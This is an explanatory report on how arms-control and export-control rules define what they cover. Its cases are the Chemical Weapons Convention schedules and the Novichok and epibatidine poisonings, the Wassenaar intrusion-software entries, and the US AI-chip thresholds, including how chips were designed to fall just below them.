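The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which Article II says are identified "for the application of verification measures". States have to declare certain activities involving these chemicals and accept inspections. The requirements are strictest for Schedule 1, which includes agents such as sarin. States also have to declare some factories that make unlisted chemicals.

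A chemical that isn't on the schedules is therefore still banned as a weapon, though it is subject to less verification. Suppose a government laboratory makes two nerve agents to poison someone, and only one is on Schedule 1. Both are chemical weapons, but the laboratory would also have broken the rules on declaring the listed one, and inspectors would have had a better chance of finding it beforehand.

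### Listing the Novichok agents

The Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, tested this arrangement. In March 2018 someone used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. A second exposure nearby that June killed a British woman. The agent was not on any schedule, and a later decision, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), describes it as "unscheduled". Britain still accused Russia of using a chemical weapon, and Russia denied involvement.

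In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) shows how broad these families were. Each has a fixed molecular core with four places where different carbon chains can attach. Two of the places can each hold any of 880 chains. The other two are on the same nitrogen atom, where swapping the chains makes no difference, so together they allow 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 combinations. Multiplying 880 × 880 × 386,760 gives about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting those with ring-shaped groups.

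Russia objected that some of these might not be very toxic, and submitted five groups of its own. For the same kinds of molecule, its proposal included only those with very short chains, which reduced the number of chemicals covered from hundreds of billions to seven. Its other groups included carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent described in patents issued to the US Army in the 1980s.

Listing a broad family of chemicals makes it harder for someone to avoid the list by adding a carbon atom, but it may also cover harmless chemicals that nobody has ever made. A short list is precise but easy to get around.

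In January 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the Western proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February the council voted down Russia's package. The OPCW's technical staff had concluded that one of the package's five groups of chemicals, the formaldoximes, did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the January decision and Burundi to the February one, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all the parties.

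The conference adopted the Western and Russian proposals together on 27 November 2019, the first time states had amended the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997. Russia had dropped the formaldoximes from its package, and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) contains the rest. Kimball writes in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia changed its position on the Western proposal after states accepted its own additions. This small-scale issue linkage worked partly because both sides wanted something on the same list.

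Both texts describe molecular structures and never use the word "Novichok", so Russia could accept the entries without admitting that it had ever had a Novichok programme. Costanzi Research explains that the entries brought the new agents under the convention's declaration and verification rules from 7 June 2020.

That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. The OPCW confirmed in October that the cause was a nerve agent, and Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) notes that it resembled those that states had just listed. Kelle reports that it combined features of two of the new entries but matched neither, so it was again unscheduled, even with 300 billion molecules on the list. It was still a chemical weapon, because the ban depended on purpose. If the ban had depended on the list, the poisoners would have found a way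 around it within three months.

### An old argument about a new poison

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) accuses Russia of breaching the Chemical Weapons Convention, although epibatidine is not on any of the convention's schedules of chemicals.

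Russia denied the poisoning and, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, also argued that epibatidine falls outside the convention, so the OPCW could not consider the matter. The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) replied that Article II covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin, and that the schedules already list saxitoxin, a natural toxin. The American reading is clearly the better one, and Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, agrees in Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026).

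Still, the episode shows a limit of good drafting. Russia lost very little by making a weak legal argument, because no court was going to rule on it. In March 2026 the Czech Republic (2026) supported a request for clarification under Article IX, the convention's procedure for questioning another party. Blum expected little more than accusations and counter-accusations.

### Chemicals used by police

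The serious remaining dispute over the definition of chemical weapons is about one permitted purpose, "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Police in many countries use tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for domestic riot control but prohibits as a method of warfare. It is less clear whether the exception also lets police use stronger chemicals that act on the brain.

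In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of people. The gas ended the siege, but 129 hostages died, according to a US State Department statement quoted by LatestLY. The department worried that governments were using the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement to hide work on weapons.

In December 2021, after years of discussion, the parties decided in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) that spraying these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The reasoning is mostly medical. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that a dose that sedates someone can be very close to one that kills, and nobody can control how much each person in a room breathes in.

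Switzerland (2022) regretted that consensus did not seem possible and asked for a vote. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* reports that the decision passed by 85 votes to 10, with Russia voting against. Quinn's *OPCW* explains that the conference prefers consensus but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The CCW, which decides by consensus, would have had to drop the proposal.

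Russia's envoy complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered. TASS quotes him as saying there are "about 10,000 such substances", with uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. His figure may be right, but the objection is weak. The decision applies only to spraying the chemicals for law enforcement, so it does not affect hospitals that use the same chemicals as anaesthetics. A list would also have had the same problem as the Novichok entries.

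A better objection is that the decision's legal force is uncertain. South Korea, for example, told the conference that the decision created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding. Ten states had just shown by their votes that they did not share that understanding. The majority could clarify what it thought the exception meant, but Russia can still claim that the treaty it ratified allows what it did in 2002.

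### What changes with AI

Negotiators could borrow the wording of the laser protocol and ban AI models "specifically designed" for, say, attacking hospital networks. AI has some of the features that made this approach work for lasers. Most uses are legitimate, and governments could ban a harmful one before they come to depend on it. But a rangefinder is usually a poor weapon for blinding people, so exempting it carries little risk. A general-purpose AI model may be better at breaking into a network than a model criminals built for the task. Developers also often discover what a model can do only after training it, so the purpose it was designed for is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

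Numerical limits like those used in Dublin are attractive for AI too, because developers can count the operations used in training much as an inspector counts bomblets. But AI mostly lacks a stable physical object to attach a number to. An inspector who opens an M483A1 shell made in 1980 will still find 88 grenades. The owner of an AI model can retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it work longer on each problem. Any of these can make it more capable without outsiders noticing a change.

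A government can also show that it has destroyed its shells much more easily than it can show that it has deleted a model. Observers can watch it blow up the stockpile and compare the number of shells with its records. If it deleted a model in front of them, it could still have a copy on another drive. Autonomous weapons are in between, because inspectors can count drones, but a software update can change how the drones choose targets.

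The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match for AI. Like chemistry, AI is a civilian industry with a small share of dangerous uses, and new variants appear faster than diplomats can list them. A ban on certain purposes would still apply to each new model, and governments could attach a list used only to determine which developers had to report their work. They could then argue about the list, as they did over Novichok, without putting the ban in doubt.

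Purposes are harder to establish for AI, however. Laboratories in other countries could find the epibatidine in Navalny's body, but whoever ran an AI system usually holds the records of what it did. The test of "types and quantities" also works less well for AI. Nobody needs several tonnes of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a single copy of a model can find software flaws both for people who repair them and for people who exploit them. A government accused of preparing an attack could say it was looking for weaknesses in its own systems, and this would often be true.

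## Intrusion software: a control list entry that had to be rewritten

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees common export control lists, added controls on tools for "intrusion software". The controls were meant to make companies get a licence before selling spyware to repressive governments, but the wording also covered ordinary computer security work. The United States did not apply them until March 2022, after its negotiators had gone back to the group to change the wording.

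### How items get onto the list

Thirty-three states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 to replace the export controls that Western countries had coordinated during the Cold War. The group now has 42 members, and its *Control Lists* page names Russia among them but not China. The members maintain one list of weapons and one of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the group's *Basic Documents* (2015), members make all joint decisions by consensus, but each decides for itself which exports to license. A member that refuses a licence reports this to the others, who can still approve a similar sale.

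Members propose changes to the lists each year. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), an Experts Group discusses the proposals, and those that reach consensus go to a plenary meeting in December for approval. Each government then has to write the changes into its own law.

Members promise to control everything on the lists, but they interpret this promise differently. In a footnote, Russia and Ukraine call the list "a reference list" that helps governments select goods. France shared this reservation until 2009. Members therefore commit to much less than they would in a treaty, which probably makes agreement easier.

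When members choose dual-use items to control, they are supposed to consider whether they can write "a clear and objective specification of the item" and control its export effectively. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) finds that export controls in general similarly assume that governments know whom they want to keep a technology from, can control its movement across borders and can define it. The last two assumptions are harder to meet for hacking tools, because anyone can email the tools and defenders often use the same ones as attackers.

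### The spyware trade and the 2013 entry

The Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Human rights organizations sued a French company over equipment it had given the Libyan government (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The campaign group Privacy International pressed the British government to restrict such exports. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated two new entries on the dual-use list, covering tools connected with intrusion software and systems that monitor internet traffic. In a statement published by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, Privacy International said it "cautiously welcomes these additions".

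Each entry on the list has a code, such as 4.A.5, where 4 stands for computers and A for equipment. D stands for software, and E for technology, which in export control mostly means technical know-how. The members created three entries for intrusion software, one under each letter. The A and D entries covered equipment and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. The E entry covered technology for the "development" of such software.

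A separate definition explains what intrusion software is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the first American attempt to apply the entries, reproduces it in full. The software must meet two conditions:

- Someone has specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat a computer's "protective countermeasures".
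- It either extracts or changes data, or alters the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Technical notes explain the terms in the definition. Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls, and protective countermeasures include sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Another note excludes some software, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes in code, and software for tracking lost devices.

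The entries control the systems that create and run intrusion software, such as the toolkits that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies, but not the software itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists*, a set of briefing slides, gives the reason: if the software were controlled, any device infected with it could be a potential export violation. A traveller might break the law by carrying an infected phone through an airport. Controlling the surrounding systems instead was sensible, but it made the controls harder to follow. The digital rights group Access Now called them "poorly understood", partly because the definition of intrusion software is separate from the text that determines what needs a licence.

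### The American draft rule

On 20 May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put the entries into American law. Companies would have needed a licence to send the listed items to any country except Canada. The bureau said the controls covered "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" and penetration testing products, which security firms use to attack a customer's network and find its weaknesses.

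For some exports, a licence would have been very hard to get. The bureau proposed a policy of "presumptive denial" for items with zero-day capabilities, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It could also have demanded parts of an applicant's source code.

The bureau later reported in the Federal Register (2021) that it had received almost 300 comments. Many argued that the entries covered more than the negotiators had intended, burdened legitimate business and could cripple security research. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition might include their protective products, because these also "hook" into a computer and modify its code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), a digital rights group, sent its comments on the last day of the consultation.

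Some of these critics had a commercial interest in looser controls. Privacy International did not, and it had campaigned for export controls on spyware, but it also objected in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft "lacks strong and clear protections" for research. Its objection is good evidence that the wording was a real problem and not only an excuse for avoiding regulation.

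The entry on internet monitoring systems was in the same draft but attracted far fewer comments, probably partly because it covered only products that performed every function on a list. Fewer companies may also have made products that came close to meeting its definition.

### When reporting a flaw is an export

Suppose a researcher in Texas discovers that a German company's medical software will run instructions hidden in an image file. To convince the company that the flaw is real, she writes a short program that gets past the computer's protections and opens its calculator. The program is harmless, but it meets the definition of intrusion software because it defeats a protective countermeasure and makes another program run instructions supplied from outside.

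The entries would not have stopped her from sending the program itself. But her unpublished explanation of how to build it was technology for the development of intrusion software, so under the draft rule she would have needed a licence to email it to Germany. Hinck notes that even sharing an exploit with a foreign national could have required one. American export rules generally exempt published information, so she could apparently have posted the same explanation online without a licence, where criminals could read it.

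The 2013 wording also caused a problem for defenders who fight botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Defenders study the criminals' control software and share it across borders to shut the networks down. That software operates and communicates with intrusion software, so it matched the 2013 wording. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) considered the possible effects on botnet work and flaw reporting a bigger concern than the more widely publicized complaints.

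The entries described what tools do, but attackers' and defenders' tools often do the same things. Cluster munitions were easier to define by their features because warning people about them doesn't require sending them abroad, as it can with intrusion software.

### A dispute inside one country

The states agreed on the entries within about three years of the first uprisings. The dispute over applying them came later, mostly inside the United States, between the government and people who had not been parties to the agreement. Davis found that in trade talks, a wide package drew new interest groups into the argument. The talks on intrusion software were narrow and confidential, which may be why many of the people most affected objected only when they saw a draft law.

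The Wassenaar text caused only part of the problem. The European Union put the original intrusion software entry on its own list in 2015. Hinck points out that the American draft removed exemptions for commercially available software and offered none for security research. Each member decides how to license exports, so the United States could have fixed some of these problems alone. But it could not change the common list without the other members, and until the list changed, they could still apply the original wording to their own researchers.

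### Getting the wording changed

The bureau withdrew its proposal after the comments and criticism from Congress. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar list. The United States added technical experts from the security community to its negotiating team, but failed that December to persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower language, according to Hinck.

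Every member had to accept the entry in 2013 because decisions required consensus. The same rule then allowed any member to block a correction. The United States could keep the controls out of its own law while it negotiated, which a treaty would probably not have allowed.

The members agreed on a revision in December 2017. The table compares it with the original, using the wording in the Federal Register.

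| Part of the controls | 2013 | After the 2017 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For the "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
| Software updates | No exclusion | Excludes products limited to basic updates and upgrades |
| Technology | No exclusion for security work | Excludes exchanges for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" |

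The 2016 talks may have partly succeeded. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* mentions the new notes on software and technology but no change to the equipment entry, which suggests that members had already agreed on the phrase "command and control" in 2016.

According to Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017), the exclusion for updates applies only if the update operates solely with the authorization of the receiving system's owner or administrator, and does not turn the updated software into intrusion software or a tool to deliver intrusion software. Without these conditions, a spyware company could have avoided the controls by calling its product an update.

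"Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, so that they can resolve it. The researcher in Texas could now email the German company without a licence. If she sent the same explanation to a curious friend at a Brazilian university, the exclusion would probably not apply, because the friend is not responsible for the repair. It also would not cover a sale to a broker who supplies intelligence agencies. The exclusion therefore depends on who receives the information and why, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows or bans chlorine depending on its purpose.

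The revision satisfied several prominent critics. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised the American delegation, welcomed it, and so did Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator. But Hinck noted that the members had kept the broad definition of intrusion software, so some legitimate tools might still fall within it.

General-purpose AI models are a borderline case that the 2013 drafters did not have to consider. The software entry covers programs "specially designed" or modified to generate intrusion software. A model trained for all kinds of programming is probably not specially designed for this, even if it can write attack code. A weaker model may count as modified if someone gives it extra training on attack code. The entry could then cover only the less dangerous of the two.

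### The American rule of 2021

The bureau published a new rule on 21 October 2021, to take effect the following January. According to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022), the bureau then postponed the date to 7 March 2022. The controls took eight years and three months to move from the Wassenaar list into American practice. More than half of that time passed after the members corrected the wording, so the bad definition cannot explain the whole delay.

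The new rule is much more permissive than the 2015 draft. An exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send the items to most countries without a licence. It does not cover the most heavily sanctioned countries, and it excludes most government buyers in a longer list of countries. It also excludes private buyers in some of those countries, although banks, insurers and hospitals there can still receive most of the items. Wherever the buyer is, an exporter cannot use the exception if it has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's authorization.

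This addresses many of the objections to the 2015 draft but makes the rule complicated. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific" and predicted that it would help with only a narrow range of exports. The bureau, however, expected most exports to qualify. In 2020, companies made 980 shipments under the existing list codes the rule affected, and only 120 went to countries where the exception would not apply.

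The bureau had no shipping records for the new codes, so it estimated the number of shipments from $6.7 billion of exports in telecommunications and computing. It assumed an average shipment of $40,000, which gives about 168,000 shipments. It then estimated that 0.03% of these, or about 50, would need a licence under the new entries. Adding the 120 gave 170 new applications a year. The bureau did not explain how it chose 0.03%, and the final number depends heavily on it.

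### Whether the controls stopped any exports

Defenders of the controls can reasonably reply that the entry was badly drafted at first and that the members fixed it. Governments can now examine sales they might not have known about before. The bureau's figure of 170 applications suggests that the revised rule leaves most security work unaffected but still gives officials some exports to review.

There is much less evidence that the controls stopped spyware from reaching repressive governments. The 170 applications are a forecast, and officials may approve any of them. Access Now cites the British government's admission that it had started controlling exports by Gamma, a surveillance company. This shows that at least one company was subject to licensing, but not how many sales the government refused. Wassenaar members report refusals to each other in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily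 count them.

Hinck reports that revelations about European companies selling surveillance toolkits to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the European Union had listed intrusion software. A better definition might not have prevented these sales, because a government that wants its companies to sell spyware can agree that the product is on the list and still grant the licence. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but automatically adopts its controls. In early 2016 it tried to define intrusion software more rigorously, but a few months later it substantially weakened its licence requirements.

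### Russia's veto and the matching lists

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its veto has been the main obstacle to new entries. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reports that Russia blocked several additions to the Wassenaar lists, although members still made incremental updates. The European Commission (2025) wrote that the export control groups had agreed few changes in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia". Even so, after the plenary of December 2025, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) said that members had "updated and improved" the lists.

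Several governments responded by controlling the blocked items themselves. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden as countries that adopted national lists covering certain emerging technologies. They could do this one item at a time because entries on a control list don't depend on each other. A state that blocks a new entry cannot stop other states from copying it into their own laws.

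The disadvantage is that separate lists can describe the same technology differently. A machine might then need a licence in the Netherlands but not in Italy, and a buyer could order it from whichever country had the looser wording. European law partly deals with this by letting one member state require licences for items on another's national list, but each government chooses whether to use that power. To support its use, the European Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

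The Commission wanted a common list instead, and needed a legal way around the veto. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains that Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation lets the Commission amend the European list in line with commitments that the member states have accepted as members of the export control groups. The items Russia blocked were not on the Wassenaar list, but in May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". This gave the Commission a basis for acting without a Wassenaar decision.

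The Commission adopted the expanded list on 8 September 2025 and published it on 14 November. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes that the additions included items EU members had endorsed but the international groups could not agree on unanimously. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reports, citing the Financial Times, that this was the first time since Russia's invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

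The update covered areas such as quantum computing, advanced materials and semiconductor manufacturing. According to LexBlog's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025), the United States had already adopted many of the same controls. Since governments on both sides of the Atlantic could describe these technologies well enough to control them, unclear categories are unlikely to have been the main reason for the deadlock in Vienna. An updated European list was due to take effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

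Matching lists cover fewer exporters than a Wassenaar entry would. Russia does not have to control the items, and other members outside the coalition can decide for themselves whether to. This may not matter much for technologies that only a few allied countries make, but it matters more for software, which programmers in many countries can write and send abroad without going through customs.

American and European officials have also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in WorldECR (2024). Russia was still listed as a member two years later. The Arrangement makes all decisions by consensus, so Russia could presumably veto its own expulsion.

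## AI chips: numerical thresholds in export controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted AI chips without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the chips to its own control list and required licences for sending them to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes the control as unilateral and commits BIS to replacing it if a multilateral group adopts one.

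BIS defined the chips by numerical limits, which seems to avoid most of the trouble that diplomats had with phrases such as "intrusion software" and "specific group of targets". Anyone with the data sheet can check whether a chip reaches the limit, without having to work out what its designers intended. Companies argued about how to calculate the number, but BIS settled that within about a year. Products designed to fall just below the limits caused more lasting trouble.

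### The 2022 test

The October 2022 rule covered any chip that met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding both directions together.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and AI developers often use numbers of only 16 or 8 bits because they can tolerate small errors. Multiplying speed by length puts these on one scale. The A100, made by the American company Nvidia, shows how this works. According to the data sheet from Nvidia (2021), it performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits:

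312 × 16 = 4,992

624 × 8 = 4,992

The A100's links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met the first condition exactly and exceeded the second by 4%. BIS probably chose the limits to include the A100.

Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. It was also the easier condition to avoid. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800* reports that Nvidia began selling a new chip, the A800, that November. Lenovo Press lists the A800 at 312 trillion operations per second, the same as the A100, so its score was also 4,992. But Nvidia's data sheet gives its link speed as 400 gigabytes per second. Adding the 64 gigabytes per second of the A100's ordinary connection to the rest of a computer would bring the total to only 464. The A800 therefore did not meet the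 link-speed condition and needed no licence.

The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher link speed, so Nvidia could not comply by selling A100s with a software limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia then made a similar version of its newer H100, with about half the link speed. It is hard to blame the company for this, since limits are published largely so that manufacturers can work out exactly what they may sell.

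### Total processing performance

In October 2023 BIS rewrote the test. It dropped the condition on link speed, around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese products, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform in theory. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, as data sheets usually do, so a chip's TPP is normally its advertised speed times the bit length. Companies add up the scores of all the processing units on the chip. If different bit lengths give different scores, the highest one counts.

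The 2023 formula closely resembles the 2022 calculation, but it resolved a disagreement. Companies had told BIS that they could calculate the old score in several ways. For example, the 2022 rule used the highest bit length of "any input or output", and AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits. A literal reading could therefore double the A100's score to 9,984, although BIS's own example in the rule used the shorter length. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. Counting a multiplication and its accompanying addition as one operation instead of two would have halved the A100's score to 2,496. The same chip's score could therefore vary by a factor of four, depending on conventions that few people outside the industry would think to ask about.

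### Performance density

BIS also worried that buyers would replace a few powerful chips with many weaker ones. It therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Its applicable area is the area, in square millimetres, of only the logic circuits made with three-dimensional transistors.

The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia split the design into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0 because its area would also have halved. The table shows how the 2023 rule treated data-centre chips bound for China.

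| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | Advance notice |
| Anything else | Anything else | Neither |

Advance notice gave BIS 25 days to decide whether the exporter could go ahead without a licence. If an A100 were split in two, each half would need a licence because its performance density exceeds 5.92. A quarter of an A100 would not, since its TPP of 1,248 is below the lowest limit. BIS presumably thought that connecting so many small chips would be too inefficient to matter.

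The A800 now needed a licence because of its TPP, however slow its links were. But three weeks after BIS announced the new rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that Nvidia already had samples of three replacements. The most important was the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits:

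148 × 16 = 2,368

296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Because its TPP is above 1,600, its performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) also had to stay below 3.2. The H20 uses the same kind of die as the H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

Nvidia kept the H20's performance density below the 3.2 threshold by using only 78 of the die's 144 blocks of processors. Disabled blocks do no calculations, but their area still counts, so they lower the density. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the H20 would have reached the threshold. The formula therefore gave Nvidia an incentive to leave nearly half of the processors on an expensive die unused.

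| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Density | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Once BIS had dropped the link-speed condition, Nvidia could give the H20 faster links than the A100. It also gave the chip very fast memory. TPP measures only arithmetic, but the speed of inference (running a finished model) usually depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory. According to *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, the H20 was 20% faster at inference than the H100, which China could not buy. IFP wanted the controls to cover inference chips and argued that inference had also become central to training and improving models. BIS had chosen a reasonable measure for training, but then found that it missed much of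 what later made a chip valuable.

### Wording that still mattered

The 2023 rule also depended on whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres. If not, the chip was exempt if its TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, exceeded that limit by 10%. Nvidia made a version for China with a TPP of 4,707, according to *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* (Tom's Hardware).

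A company might sell a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 5 in two versions, one for gamers and one for servers. The exporter would have to notify BIS before sending the server version to China but not the gaming version, even if the silicon were identical. Evidence of each version's purpose would be in design documents and brochures, as it could be for a blinding laser.

BIS also had to fit the thresholds into a control list that already had other categories. A computer with a powerful AI chip, for example, could already be on the list because of its encryption. In 2022 BIS covered such items with a general phrase that applied to anything else on the list with the same performance. Companies complained that they could not apply it, so BIS added the thresholds to nine existing entries, including the one for systems that create or deliver intrusion software.

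### The control on model weights

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS published a much broader rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and created a new entry, 4E091, for model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that the entry applied to closed models, whose weights the developer has not published. It covered those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless they were less capable than the best model with published weights. The boundary would therefore have moved whenever someone released a stronger open model.

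A threshold for weights is harder to check than one for chips. An official can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet, but would need the developer's training records to find out how many operations went into producing a file of weights. Weights are also easy to send abroad, like hacking tools.

BIS never tested the control in practice. Exporters had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That same month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies and American allies had protested the rule's effects, and that BIS formally removed the weights entry in November 2026. Because the protests concerned the whole rule, its withdrawal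 is only weak evidence that the definition of model weights was bad.

### Licences on both sides of the line

The H20 complied with the published limits, but in 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence anyway. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China* describes reports that Nvidia then planned a weaker version with much less memory. Later that year the government agreed to allow some sales. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20, apparently to make companies buy Chinese chips, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

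The H200, by contrast, has more than six times the H20's processing power, as CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes. Its TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the 4,800 limit, but in December 2025 the news site Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow its export. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS reviews licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists some of the conditions, including testing in the United States, enough supply for American buyers and checks on who will use the chips remotely.

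The government had restricted a chip below the limits and moved to allow sales of one far above them. Disputes over the formula then mattered less, because Nvidia's access to China depended more on the president's policy than on a chip's exact total processing performance (TPP).

Limits on the power of individual chips also don't cap how many a developer can buy, and a developer can often make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. IFP estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. With unrestricted H200 sales, that ratio could fall to between 6.7 and 1.2, depending mainly on Chinese demand and how American companies used their newer chips. IFP favours tight controls, and its estimates rest on many assumptions.

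### From shipped chips to rented computing power

Export controls traditionally apply when someone sends an object to another country. But a Chinese company can use chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in Malaysia over the internet.

In October 2023, BIS cited reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules. It already required licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it confirmed that requirement in guidance issued in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries like Malaysia had been able to get advanced chips. But the requirement depended on who bought the chips, so it did not apply if a Malaysian company bought them and rented them to a Chinese one.

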